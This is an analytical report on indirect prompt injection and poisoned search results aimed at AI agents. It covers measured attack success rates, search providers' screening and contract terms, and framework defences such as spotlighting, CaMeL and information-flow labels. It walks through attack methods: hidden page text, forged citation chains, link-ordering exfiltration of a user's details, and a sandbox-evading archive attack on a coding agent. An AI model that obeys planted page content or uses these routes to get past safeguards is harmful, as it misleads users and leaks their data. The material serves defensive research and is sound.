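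Dong and colleagues examined summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning to explain its low attack success rate. Attacks succeeded in about 15% of the runs in which the summary discussed the credibility of sources, and in about 35% of the others. Asking the model for more reasoning effort did not clearly help, so the subject of the reasoning may matter more than its length.

They also report that attacks succeeded in 151 of the 178 runs in which GPT-5-mini did not reflect on the search results. This figure is doubtful because it comes from a tally of 274 successful attacks in 842 runs, while two other tallies of the same number of runs each show 150. If the 151 successes and 27 failures were swapped, the first tally would also total 150. Attacks would then have succeeded in only 27 of the 178 runs, and reflecting on the results would have made little difference.

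### Warnings, filters and a ready-made framework

Many developers add a line to the system prompt warning the model that websites may be unreliable. When Dong and colleagues tried this, the attack success rate barely changed. They also tested a filter that used GPT-4.1-mini to check each result before the agent read it. The filter caught 44.2% of the planted pages and cut the attack success rate by roughly half.

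GPT-4.1-mini could therefore recognise many bad pages when that was its only job, but it used the same kind of page when answering a question. Dong and colleagues found that, as a filter, it mostly caught pages written with little effort to look genuine. The attack success rate rose when they asked for convincing pages, which they had not done at first. The filter would probably catch fewer pages by a careful attacker.

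Chen and colleagues tested a longer warning with three models. The warning ranks types of evidence and instructs the agent to find two or three independent sources for a claim and to treat all retrieved text as potentially hostile. They also tested the same models in OpenClaw's default framework, without the warning. The table shows the overall ASRs.

| Model | Basic agent | With the long warning | In OpenClaw |
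|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The long warning helped all three models, but it did not stop the citation chain on Gemini 3 Flash, where the attack success rate rose from 65.9% to 68.2%, or one more case out of 44. A rule about finding several sources is a weak defence against an attacker who has supplied several. The rule requires independent sources, which should exclude the attacker's, but the model cannot easily check whether sources are independent.

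OpenClaw lowered ASR for two models and slightly raised it for Gemini 3 Flash. With a single forged authority, Gemini's ASR rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. Chen and colleagues did not identify which part of OpenClaw was responsible. These results, like GPT-5-mini's with deep research, suggest that developers have to test the model and framework together.

The comparison also required adding an instruction to OpenClaw that told the models to search. Without it, Gemini 3 Flash searched in only 29% of cases and MiniMax M2.7 in 0.3%. MiniMax would have had a very low attack success rate because it almost never read the planted pages.

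Asking the model to review its own answer would not have been reliable either. When attacks on consumer technology questions succeeded, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average. GPT-5.4-mini, which was not told whether an attack had taken place, rated the same answers at 0.30.

### How to read an attack success rate

Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 0.0% means that none of SearchGEO's 264 attack cases succeeded. The true rate for attacks of this kind could still be above zero. If each attack has a chance *p* of success and the cases are independent, the chance that all 264 fail is (1 − *p*)²⁶⁴. A standard upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

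(1 − *p*)²⁶⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/264) ≈ 1.1%

If Claude's true rate were above its upper limit, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. That limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. GPT-5.4-mini's measured rate of 0.8% is below it, so this test cannot show which model is more resistant.

The cases are also unlikely to be independent, because they consist of 44 questions with six attacks on each. A model that knows a lot about diabetes supplements may resist all six attacks on a question about them for the same reason. If the question alone decides the outcome, there are only 44 independent trials and the upper limit rises to about 6.6%. The appropriate limit is somewhere between that figure and the one that assumes all the cases are independent.

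Small differences between scores for a single attack also mean little, because with 44 questions, one extra success adds 2.3 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash's scores for fake consensus (72.7%) and the citation chain (65.9%) are only three questions apart.

Results also vary between runs of apparently the same test. Dong and colleagues report attack success rates of 77.8%, 74.6% and 66.6% in different experiments with GPT-4.1-mini, tool calling and Google results. This variation could easily explain a five-point gap between two models.

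ASR depends heavily on the choice of test cases. GPT-4.1-mini's ASR with the search workflow fell from 90.5% to 76.4% when Qwen3-8B, rather than o4-mini, wrote SafeSearch's cases. In a separate set of advertising cases, o4-mini's ASR was 49.7% on those that had fooled only Qwen3-8B and 86.4% on those that had also fooled GPT-5-mini. It is risky to compare a SafeSearch score with a SearchGEO score because SafeSearch's cases had all worked on at least one model and the two studies defined success differently.

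Both studies used pages that were not adapted to the model under test. A real attacker could try a page on a popular assistant and rewrite it until it worked. Chen and colleagues also used invented brands, so their test does not cover someone promoting a real but inferior product that the model already has information about. The newest models they tested date from spring 2026, and those in SafeSearch date from 2025, so neither set of scores covers later releases.

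### From test scores to harm in use

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* shows that planted documents change far fewer answers when search has to find them first. The researchers tested two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on 641 hard research questions, and generated documents supporting a wrong answer to each. When they forced a planted document into the search results, about 80% of the answers were the planted ones. When they put one planted document per question into a collection of more than 100,000 clean documents and let the search tool find it, the larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of questions. With three less specific documents per question, it did so for 18.5%.

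If the larger model accepted a document just as readily in both tests, the search tool found the planted document for roughly 29% of the questions (22.9 divided by 80). The figure could be lower on the open web, because a planted page would compete with vastly more pages and Salesforce used a simple keyword-based ranking with no information about a site's reputation. It could also be higher, because an attacker can work to raise a page's ranking.

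The questions may also have made the second stage easier for the attacker. Even with clean documents, the larger model answered only 21.9% of them correctly, so it often had no good answer to compare with the planted one. Both models searched less and reported more confidence after reading a planted document. Salesforce, which uses these results to promote its own defences, did not test a model as resistant as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

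SafeSearch and SearchGEO skip the first stage by design. Dong and colleagues chose simulation because manipulating real search rankings could harm other people, and they warn against treating ASR as an estimate of how often deployed agents fail. When they repeated part of their test with results from Jina and Tavily instead of Google, GPT-4.1-mini's ASR stayed between 66.6% and 69.1%. The researchers added the planted page to the results themselves, so no provider had a chance to exclude it, and the similar rates don't show that the three services are equally safe.

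The harm from bad search results depends on more than the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant answers 10 million questions a day, a bad page reaches the model for one question in 1,000, and the ASR is 30%. The assistant then gives 3,000 bad answers a day, or 0.03% of the total. Only some of the users who get those answers will act on them, and only some of those who do will lose anything. With the same ASR, there would be 100 times as many bad answers if attackers' pages reached the model for one question in ten.

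Nobody has measured these quantities together for a real product, but Dong and colleagues made two observations with ordinary search results. In the first, GPT-4.1 wrote a plausible question for each of 1,000 fictional people, and the team collected Google's top ten results where available. GPT-4.1 judged that 380 of the 8,933 results (the 4.3% mentioned earlier) came from content farms or similar sites. If such results were spread evenly, about one search in five would have at least one in its top five. They probably cluster around certain topics, which would mean fewer searches are affected. A content farm is also a much weaker threat than a page written to mislead.

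For its second observation, SafeSearch asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions, with and without search. The answer changed in 46 cases. A manual review found that most of these changes made the model more accepting of risky or unproven treatments, often because it had read sources such as personal blogs. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same borderline question. Qwen3-8B also had one of the highest attack success rates in SafeSearch, so a stronger model might have changed fewer answers. Still, nobody had planted anything in these results, and a 4.6% rate would mean many changed answers if many people ask such questions.

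Tests of live products include both stages. *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven products: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, TextCortex, Grok, Doubao and Kimi. In these tests, 47% of responses were risky, and 34% cited harmful content directly in the answer. Some of the other risky responses cited a malicious site but warned the user about it.

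These percentages are high partly because of how the team chose its queries. They started with 100 confirmed malicious sites and had GPT-4o pick five keywords from each site's title and headings. One site imitated Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, and the resulting query was "Aave, Dashboard, explorer, interface, markets". The 47% therefore applies to searches that closely match a known malicious site, unlike most people's searches. Asking in ordinary sentences lowered the risk, while entering the site's address raised it.

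Luo, Peng and colleagues published a revised version of the same study, *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, in August 2025. In the abstract, they state that AI search engines were both safer and more useful than traditional ones. According to their conference slides, the products became safer than traditional search after the team had emailed the companies about the problem. The companies may have blocked the sites in the test without getting better at recognising new ones.

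Luo and colleagues also built a defence that checks an answer and its links with separate tools, and found that it worked better than instructions in a prompt. In the first version of the study, it dealt with about 83% of high-risk responses but labelled 34.4% of harmless web addresses as malicious. In the published version, which used different tools, they reported that the defence lost about 10.7% of the available information.

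The team also set up documentation for a fake digital currency platform, similar to the pages behind the stolen wallet. According to the slides by Luo and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini with search was still misled by it after the companies made their improvements.

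## What do search providers check, and what do their contracts promise?

Brave, Tavily, Exa, Microsoft and Google might each have caught some of the pages that researchers planted in search results, but they publish little about how they screen results. They may still screen them and keep their methods private to make them harder to evade. In their contracts, Brave and Tavily give no warranty about their results, and neither does Microsoft for its standard Bing service. Tavily also makes its customers responsible for vetting what they receive.

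### Which checks the providers describe

A search provider can demote or remove spam, filter out adult content, block known phishing and malware sites, and look for instructions aimed at a model. Of these checks, only spam controls could remove the three Brackenfix pages, and only if they detected that one company had made all three.

The providers describe their adult filters in the most detail. For ordinary web search, Brave sets the filter to "moderate" by default. Brave also has a separate service that supplies page text to language models. According to Brave's *AI Search*, this service filters only local results unless the developer asks for a filter on the rest. A developer who moves an application from ordinary search to the AI service could therefore lose the filter on other results without changing a setting. Brave's *Safe Search* says that the moderate setting on Brave's own search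 site still allows some links to adult pages but excludes content flagged as unlawful.

Novita AI resells Exa's search service, and its guide, *Exa Search*, lists an option to filter "unsafe content" from the results. The option is off by default, and Novita does not define "unsafe", so it might cover pornography, malware or both. Microsoft's *Query parameters* describes an adult filter in the company's old Bing search APIs, which were scheduled for retirement in August 2025. The terms and product page for Web IQ, Microsoft's newer search service for AI agents, mention no such filter, although the technical reference would more usually describe one.

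Providers mostly give customers tools to filter out spam themselves. Exa's *What search APIs support exclude-domain lists to filter out low-quality content farms?* (2025) warns that spam sites supply a significant portion of web search results and can confuse models. Exa's solution is to let customers write a list of domains to exclude. Brave's Goggles work in a similar way. Both tools depend on knowing which sites are bad, and an attacker can always register a new domain.

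Microsoft ranks Web IQ's results by authority as well as relevance and freshness, which should count against an unknown site. Microsoft does not explain how it measures authority. The scammers behind the stolen wallet posted documentation on GitHub and Stack Exchange, so measuring authority by site would have helped them.

Microsoft also has a large blocklist, SmartScreen. Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) says that when Copilot controls the Edge browser, SmartScreen blocks sites confirmed as scams, phishing or malware, and the agent cannot bypass the warning page. Another tool, Prompt Shields, checks whether data from a page is malicious. Microsoft lists it among protections that are "currently live or in testing". Both tools belong to a browser product, and Microsoft does not mention either in Web IQ's terms or on its product page. A Web IQ customer therefore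 cannot tell whether either tool has checked the results.

Brave lists no setting in its AI service to check for malware or planted instructions, but it could run such a check without one. Even a good blocklist takes time to add new scams, and the domain in the wallet theft was only about two months old when the victim lost his money.

Gemini's URL context tool reads specific pages whose addresses developers supply. According to a mirrored Japanese copy of Google's guide, *URL context*, the system runs a content moderation check on each address and marks any that fail as unsafe. The description of the check does not define "unsafe". Google's scan of Common Crawl shows that the company can find planted instructions in bulk, but not that it removes them from the search results it sends to Gemini.

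Microsoft has a public rule against planted instructions. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* quotes Bing's warning that it may demote or delist sites that attempt prompt injection against "language models used by Bing". A delisted page would probably disappear from Web IQ too, because Microsoft built Web IQ on Bing's search infrastructure. But Bing doesn't say in the rule how it finds offenders, and the rule's wording does not cover the models that Microsoft's customers run.

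### How invisible text becomes ordinary text

Providers that serve AI applications often send text extracted from the page, and the extraction can remove the signs that somebody hid part of it. A web page's HTML contains its words, and styling rules called CSS determine how those words look and whether they appear in a browser. A simple extractor keeps the text and ignores the styling, including any that made text invisible.

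Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes a small test of this on a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained five instructions that were invisible to a human visitor and a visible note to AI assistants. The extractor dropped two of the invisible instructions, one in a code comment and one in an image's alt text, the description that a browser gives to people who cannot see the image. The other three reached the model as ordinary text, as did the visible note. One of those three told the model to tell the user that a subscription was free, although the visible text gave its price as £52.

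Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, including through an agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the model answered correctly, reported the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. This test used one page on one person's home system, so it illustrates how hidden text gets through but is weak evidence of how often an attack would work. The larger experiment by Khodayari and colleagues, described earlier, is better evidence of that.

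The extractor determines which text is kept. Microsoft's contract for Web IQ allows customers to feed a model the alt text and metadata around images and videos, whereas Saxton's extractor ignored alt text, among other places. A developer who has tested one provider's output for hidden text therefore cannot assume that another's will be the same.

Brave returns only the passages that best match the query, which probably removes some planted instructions by accident. For example, an instruction to email a file is a poor match for a query about bin collections. This filtering would not remove a false price, which matches a question about the price as well as the true one does.

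The text may also come from a stored copy. Exa's *Search API guide for coding agents* describes a setting for how fresh the extracted content must be and advises developers to omit it from most searches. Agents could therefore keep receiving a scam page for a while after its host deletes it.

A provider could load each page as a browser does and discard any text that never appears on the screen. This would take more computing than reading the HTML, and it would lose useful material, since many legitimate pages keep answers behind menus and "read more" buttons. A strict filter would also treat harmless guidance for AI systems as an injection. For example, the text of Microsoft's product page for Web IQ opens with a paragraph of guidance for agents, including advice to put the user's instructions first and to ask before deleting or sending anything.

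### Who pays when a result does harm

Suppose a developer builds a coding assistant on one of these services, and a user loses $2,500 after the assistant recommends code from a fraudulent page. Three contracts show who would bear the loss: Brave's *Search API Terms of Use* (2026), Tavily's *Terms of Services Agreement* and Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025). The Microsoft service gives applications a language model's summary of Bing results. Enterprise products such as Azure Foundry have separate terms.

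| Term | Brave | Tavily | Grounding with Bing Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty that results are accurate or safe | None | None | None |
| Outside claims that the provider covers | Intellectual property claims about the API or its documentation | None | Intellectual property claims about the service |
| Outside claims that the customer covers | Claims about its application or its users' actions | Losses arising from its use of the service | Claims that its use broke the law or harmed someone |
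| General limit on the provider's liability | 12 months' fees | 3 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

Brave declines to guarantee that results are secure or "free of harmful code". Its promise to cover intellectual property claims excludes search results, so it would not protect a customer whose assistant had repeated a copyrighted page. If the user in the example sued Brave, the developer would have to cover Brave's losses, including its lawyers' fees, because the claim relates to the developer's application. The limit of 12 months' fees protects only Brave. Brave promises reasonable safeguards for customers' queries but makes no similar promise about the results it returns.

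Tavily makes customers "solely responsible for vetting, evaluating, and using the output" and solely liable for their applications. Customers must also guarantee that their applications and data contain no virus that could harm Tavily's systems, but Tavily offers them no such guarantee. If the developer pays $100 a month, Tavily's liability is capped at $300 and Brave's at $1,200, both less than the user lost. Those caps apply only to the types of claim that the contract allows, and Tavily, for example, excludes property damage and lost profits. Courts may not enforce all of these clauses.

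Tavily's terms also state that the AI tools it uses to produce results are outside its control and not part of its service, and that customers use them at their own risk. The text Tavily returns by default is a machine-generated summary. If the summariser dropped a page's warning about a dangerous command, the customer would bear the risk of an error it could not prevent. A developer who buys through a reseller also cannot hold Tavily to the reseller's promises.

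Tavily's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), updated on 21 October, gives customers a still broader duty to vet. Tavily "does not verify" the accuracy or suitability of any output. The customer must check all of it "independently and thoroughly" before relying or acting on it, with review by qualified professionals where appropriate. An agent that runs a command seconds after a search leaves no time for professional review, so its developer could comply only by adding an automatic check or making the agent wait for someone's approval.

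Microsoft supplies Bing output "with all faults" and accepts no liability for harm to users who rely on it. The contract limits each party's liability to 12 months' fees, except under their duties to defend each other in court. If a user's claim alleged that the developer's use of the service had harmed someone, the developer would have to defend Microsoft against it. The developer could therefore owe Microsoft far more than a year's fees, while Microsoft would owe the developer much less for a bad result.

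For Web IQ, Microsoft leaves warranties and liability limits to the customer's main agreement. Under the Web IQ terms, Microsoft reviews customers rather than web pages. Each customer must describe its proposed use, register every application separately and wait for approval. Customers may not use the service where a failure could lead to death or serious injury. This review could keep Web IQ out of a dangerous product, but it would not stop an approved application from receiving a fraudulent page.

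Unless Microsoft grants an exemption, Web IQ customers must also report, within 15 minutes of each response, which results their application used and which cited sources the user acted on. Most search providers learn little about what happens to their results. These reports could help Microsoft notice a new site that suddenly appears in many answers, though Microsoft does not state in the terms that it uses them this way.

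### Limits on logging and testing

The contracts also restrict what a developer may keep. Brave allows only the temporary storage an application needs to operate. Microsoft generally forbids Bing customers from copying or storing output. It requires Web IQ customers to delete content as soon as a request is complete, although they may keep the model's summaries in a user's chat history for up to 30 days. After a theft, the developer may therefore have no copy of the page that misled the assistant, and the attacker may have changed or removed the original.

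Web IQ also bars customers from leaving out a result when their application shows results as an ordinary ranked list, unless Microsoft agrees or the law requires it. A developer who removed a suspected scam could therefore be in breach. The rule does not apply to results that a customer feeds to a language model.

The contracts also restrict testing. Brave prohibits using its search results to evaluate or benchmark AI models, so a developer who wanted to compare how several models handle suspicious pages from Brave would apparently need its permission. Microsoft bans using Web IQ content to evaluate or improve any language model or service, which could rule out using past results to improve a scanner. Tavily forbids customers to disclose any analysis of its performance to outsiders, and its usage policy prohibits vulnerability tests without written permission. Companies have ordinary commercial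 reasons for such clauses, including keeping competitors from copying their results, but the clauses also make it harder to find out how much screening the providers do.

Exa is more open to security research. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* authorises good-faith testing of its API and waives any Exa terms that would prevent such testing. But the policy excludes websites that Exa does not own, and it does not mention planted instructions, so a researcher could not be sure that Exa would treat a hostile page in its results as a flaw in its service.

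### What the providers advertise

Tavily makes much bigger claims in its marketing than in its contract. In its usage policy, it states that it does not verify output. But in an announcement of a partnership with Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, Tavily claims that the combined service ensures "only verified, high-quality, and structured data reaches AI systems". It lists prompt injection, data poisoning and misinformation among the threats that Pillar guards against. Pillar Security's *Pillar partners with Tavily to secure web access for AI agents* repeats much of the announcement's wording.

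The two statements might be compatible if "verified" means that software has scanned the text for attacks, while the policy concerns accuracy and suitability. Few customers would read the announcement that way, especially as it promises protection against misinformation. Tavily gives no detection rate or count of false alarms, and it does not make clear whether all customers get the protection or only those who also buy from Pillar. The misinformation claim needs particularly good evidence because many planted pages got past the filter that Dong and colleagues tested.

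You.com, another company that sells web search to AI developers, argues that the retrieval system should do the filtering. In *When the Web Page Fights Back*, its head of security, Pridgen (2026), describes a research agent that reads a hostile page and lets it influence the next query. Each new query brings in more pages of the attacker's choosing, until the agent has written a fluent, well-cited report on the wrong question. A reviewer who checked only the final report could miss this. Pridgen recommends that retrieval systems remove or flag invisible text and commands in code comments before the model reads the page, and that the agent return to the user's original question before each search.

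He describes a greater danger than the test results support. He writes that a model gives a planted command the same weight as its system prompt, but hidden commands almost never worked in the tests by Chen and colleagues. His argument that a model will sometimes fail and should not be the only defence is better supported. His proposed filter would do nothing about the visible, false documentation in the wallet theft.

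Pridgen ends by recommending You.com's own products, which return "structured, source-bounded content" meant to keep page text from being mistaken for instructions. He does not claim that they perform the filtering he recommends, and he offers no test of them. Separate fields for each source help developers label the text, which makes an attack harder but not impossible.

Microsoft advertises Web IQ's results as "ready to inject into your model's context window with no post-processing required". This is mainly a claim about convenient formatting, but a developer could easily take it to mean that nobody needs to check the text first. Microsoft's evidence for the service consists of figures on answer quality, speed and token use, none of which measures resistance to hostile pages.

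No independent test of any provider's screening seems to be available. The closest published checks are automated scans of add-ons that teach agents to use Tavily. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *tavily-best-practices* (2026), a scan from March, rated one such add-on "safe" but noted that its examples include no markers to separate retrieved text from instructions. Snyk's *tavily* (2026), from April, rated another medium risk because the add-on tells agents to use web content that could contain planted instructions. Both scans examined the add-ons' instructions and code, and neither tested what Tavily returns from a hostile page.

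## What can an agent framework do with content nobody has vetted?

Brave, Tavily and Microsoft leave their customers to deal with whatever a search returns, so the agent framework is often the first software that could check a page before the model reads it. A framework can mark the text as untrusted, look for suspicious passages and remove them, or restrict what the agent may do after reading it. Only restrictions can guarantee that an instruction planted in a page won't make the agent take an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, but they don't guarantee that the agent's answer is true.

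### What happens by default

Agent frameworks usually run a tool-calling loop, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a basic planner in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The framework gives each message a role: system, user, assistant or tool. A stranger's web page and a record from the company's own database both arrive as tool messages, and the loop handles them the same way. The LangChain and LlamaIndex connectors described earlier feed content into this kind of loop without checking it.

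The tag that gives a passage's role is a weak signal to the model. In blog posts on prompt injection, the programmer Simon Willison summarises research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who found that a passage's style influences models more than its role tag does (Willison (2026)). Text that imitates a model's own reasoning can therefore influence the model more than it should.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) claims that most agents in production rely on a warning in the system prompt or a hand-written list of permitted actions, though it cites no survey. In May 2026 Microsoft added a stricter defence called FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents. FIDES is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. It labels text by its source, but any tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. If that tool is a search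 tool, every web page it returns would count as trusted. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer for search, but more legitimate actions would fail until developers had labelled all their tools.

Owners of OpenClaw, the personal assistant in Chen and colleagues' tests, can add their own rules to its prompt. Fernando Irarrázaval did this and then invited the public to email his assistant and extract a secret from it. His rules told the model, Claude Opus 4.6, never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data out because of something in an email. According to Willison, 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none worked. The assistant wasn't tested without the rules, so it is unclear how much they helped. Willison gives much of the credit to the model's training and still advises against using such a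 system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

### What the Model Context Protocol asks of clients

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. A server offers a tool, such as web search, and a client in the agent's software calls the tool and receives the result.

The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), requires servers to sanitize tool outputs ("MUST") but only recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model ("SHOULD"). In technical standards, a developer may set aside a "should" for a good reason, so a client that passes web pages straight to the model can still comply. For a search tool, the server with the stricter duty may belong to the search provider, but Tavily's contract makes the customer responsible for vetting.

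The specification's security rules do not define "sanitize" or "validate". The one check the specification explains in detail compares a result with a schema, which lists the expected fields and the type of data in each. If a weather tool's schema requires the temperature to be a number, the client should reject a result with a word in that field. This check offers little protection for search, because page text is a string of characters, which can contain anything, including the hidden request for a pancake recipe.

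Under the specification, clients must treat a server's description of how its tool behaves as untrusted unless they trust the server. Servers can add notes to a tool's results giving the intended audience, the priority and the date of the last change, but there is no standard note for marking text as written by a stranger.

This version, released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), removed the opening handshake between client and server but kept the recommendation on tool results word for word from the November version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). That may change. In March, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed five open proposals for new annotations, including a draft by GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels. The two companies wrote it after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. Such labels would give frameworks a standard way to identify text from the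 open web, provided that the server applied them honestly.

### Marking the text as untrusted

A framework can change how retrieved text looks so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In all three, the framework alters the text before adding it to the prompt, and uses the system prompt to explain the alteration and tell the model not to obey any instructions in the altered text.

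Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a chosen symbol, so that "restart the server" becomes "restart^the^server". Encoding converts the whole text into another format such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A capable model can read base64 without help.

The researchers generated 1,000 documents with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. The table shows how often GPT-3.5-Turbo obeyed when its task was to summarise the document.

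| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50–60% |
| Warning in the system prompt | Almost unchanged |
| Warning and delimiting | About half the original rate |
| Warning and datamarking | 3.1% |
| Warning and encoding | 0.0% |

When the task was to answer questions about the document, planted instructions still succeeded against datamarking 8.0% of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.0% with GPT-4. Datamarking did not harm GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on four ordinary language tests, but encoding did, because the model could not decode text reliably. Encoding's perfect score with GPT-3.5-Turbo may therefore come partly from the model failing to understand the document, including the planted instruction. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

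An attacker who learns the delimiters can put a closing marker in a page so that the text after it appears to be outside the retrieved content. Datamarking is harder to imitate, because a developer can choose a symbol that normal text never contains and strip it from incoming pages first. But datamarking replaces spaces, which can carry meaning in program code, so it may not suit the code that the programmer's assistant most often retrieves.

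These results come from 2023 models and one simple kind of attack. Google later tried a version of spotlighting with Gemini, inserting a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails. Hines and colleagues had designed such markers as a continuous signal of where the text came from, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that they work mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases the model would otherwise obey. It adds that the defence would probably work poorly against attacks in some languages. If the markers mostly garble familiar attack phrases, an attacker can look for phrases that survive.

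Marking also doesn't help with the Brackenfix pages, because they are already identified to the model as search results and the user wants it to use their content.

### Finding and removing suspicious text

A framework can send each result to a classifier, a separate program that estimates how likely the text is to contain an attack. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the framework drops the result, removes the suspicious passage or holds it for review. The security company Trail of Bits offers an open-source wrapper for MCP applications that works this way. It can filter content through LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source safety checks, and quarantine responses. It also strips control characters, invisible codes that can change what a terminal displays.

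Because planted instructions are rare, even an accurate classifier would mostly flag harmless pages. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages in a million. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For a million pages, the share of flagged pages that contain a planted instruction is:

(0.99 × 8) / (0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 999,992) ≈ 0.08%

That is about one in 1,260, with about 10,000 false alarms. The share would be higher in actual search results if attackers had pushed their pages up the rankings. A developer who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms will let more attacks through.

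Attackers can also test their wording against a classifier. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues bypassed a combination of two defences with a 100% success rate and 12 others with similar ease. All of these defences were probabilistic, meaning they make an attack less likely to work but don't rule it out. Screening for false evidence is probably even harder, because the filter Dong and colleagues tested missed more than half of the planted pages.

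A classifier can check the agent's next action as well as the text it has read. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that checks each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most plans in August 2026. According to Willison, it would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in one company-run test. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three current Claude models in auto mode on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

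By the method used earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts are independent and about 4.1% if only the 72 scenarios are. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon reported a different attack that he says works 80% of the time. In this attack, Claude Code downloads and unpacks an archive, then runs code that loads a standard component, without noticing that a file from the archive has replaced that component. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

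A reader pointed out, and Willison agreed, that Rehberger's attack involves no planted instruction, because the model never follows a command from the website. Even so, each step looked ordinary, so checking actions one at a time could miss the attack. Rehberger advises running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys. An attack could still succeed there, but the attacker would find little to steal.

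### Fixed rules on actions

Sandboxes and simple rules on tools limit an agent without anyone having to judge the text it reads. For example, Claude's chat product opens web pages with a tool called web_fetch. An attacker could plant an instruction in that text to open an address ending in the user's private details, which would send those details to the attacker's server. Anthropic therefore allowed the tool to visit only exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned.

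The rule had an exception for links on pages that Claude had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and told Claude that it had to spell out the user's name by following the links. The site had supplied every address, but the order in which Claude opened them revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic has since removed the exception. This makes the tool safer, but it can no longer follow a link from one page of documentation to the next unless a search also returns the second page.

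### Separating the planner from the reader

A more general defence is the "Dual LLM" pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 and which divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software connects the two and gives the privileged model only a name for the text, such as "result 1", so that it can refer to a page without reading it.

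*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which builds on this idea. Suppose the programmer asks the assistant to look up an error and email the fix to the team lead. The privileged model reads only this request and writes a short Python program that runs a search, has the quarantined model extract the fix, and emails it to the lead. A custom interpreter then runs the program, records the origin of every piece of data, and checks a security policy before each tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025).

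A planted request for the project's passwords would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. The program contains no line that reads the passwords, and the request cannot add one. CaMeL returns to the remedy Hardy preferred for Tymshare's compiler by keeping the permissions in the interpreter instead of the prompt.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) rates it as much more secure than spotlighting or removing unneeded tools, and calls the downside "comparatively modest". Kolluri and colleagues, however, put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30% for designs of this type, including their own.

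How much this design limits the agent depends on the task. CaMeL's planner can write the email program in advance because the steps are the same whatever the search finds. If the programmer asks the assistant to follow whichever instructions fix the error, the steps depend on the page, and the planner cannot choose them because it is not allowed to read the page. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects the design to limit agents less as models get better at planning and writing code, but better planning will not help where the plan depends on information that the design withholds from the planner.

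### A worked example of labels

FIDES, the system in Microsoft's Agent Framework, uses information-flow control. It labels data by origin and sensitivity, carries the labels through every step, and uses them to decide which actions to block. In the research version by Costa and colleagues, each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it. When the model reads several pieces of data, the framework combines their labels, so one untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted, and only people on every list may read anything derived from that context.

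Suppose the programmer asks the assistant to look up the error, compare the suggested fix with a private configuration file, and email the team lead. One of the search results contains a planted instruction to send the file to an outside address.

| The model reads | Integrity of the context | Who may read the context |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The search result | Untrusted | Anyone |
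| The private file | Untrusted | Programmer and team lead |

The file is itself trusted, but it cannot restore the integrity that the search result removed. Let *S* be the set of people who may read the context and *R* the recipients of an email. Kolluri and colleagues give a rule for tools that send data out, which permits the email if:

the context is trusted, or *R* ⊆ *S*

Suppose the model follows the planted instruction and outputs a call to email the file to the outside address. The call fails both tests because the context is untrusted and the outside address is not in *S*. The framework blocks it before the email tool runs. An email to the team lead would pass the second test, even though the context is untrusted.

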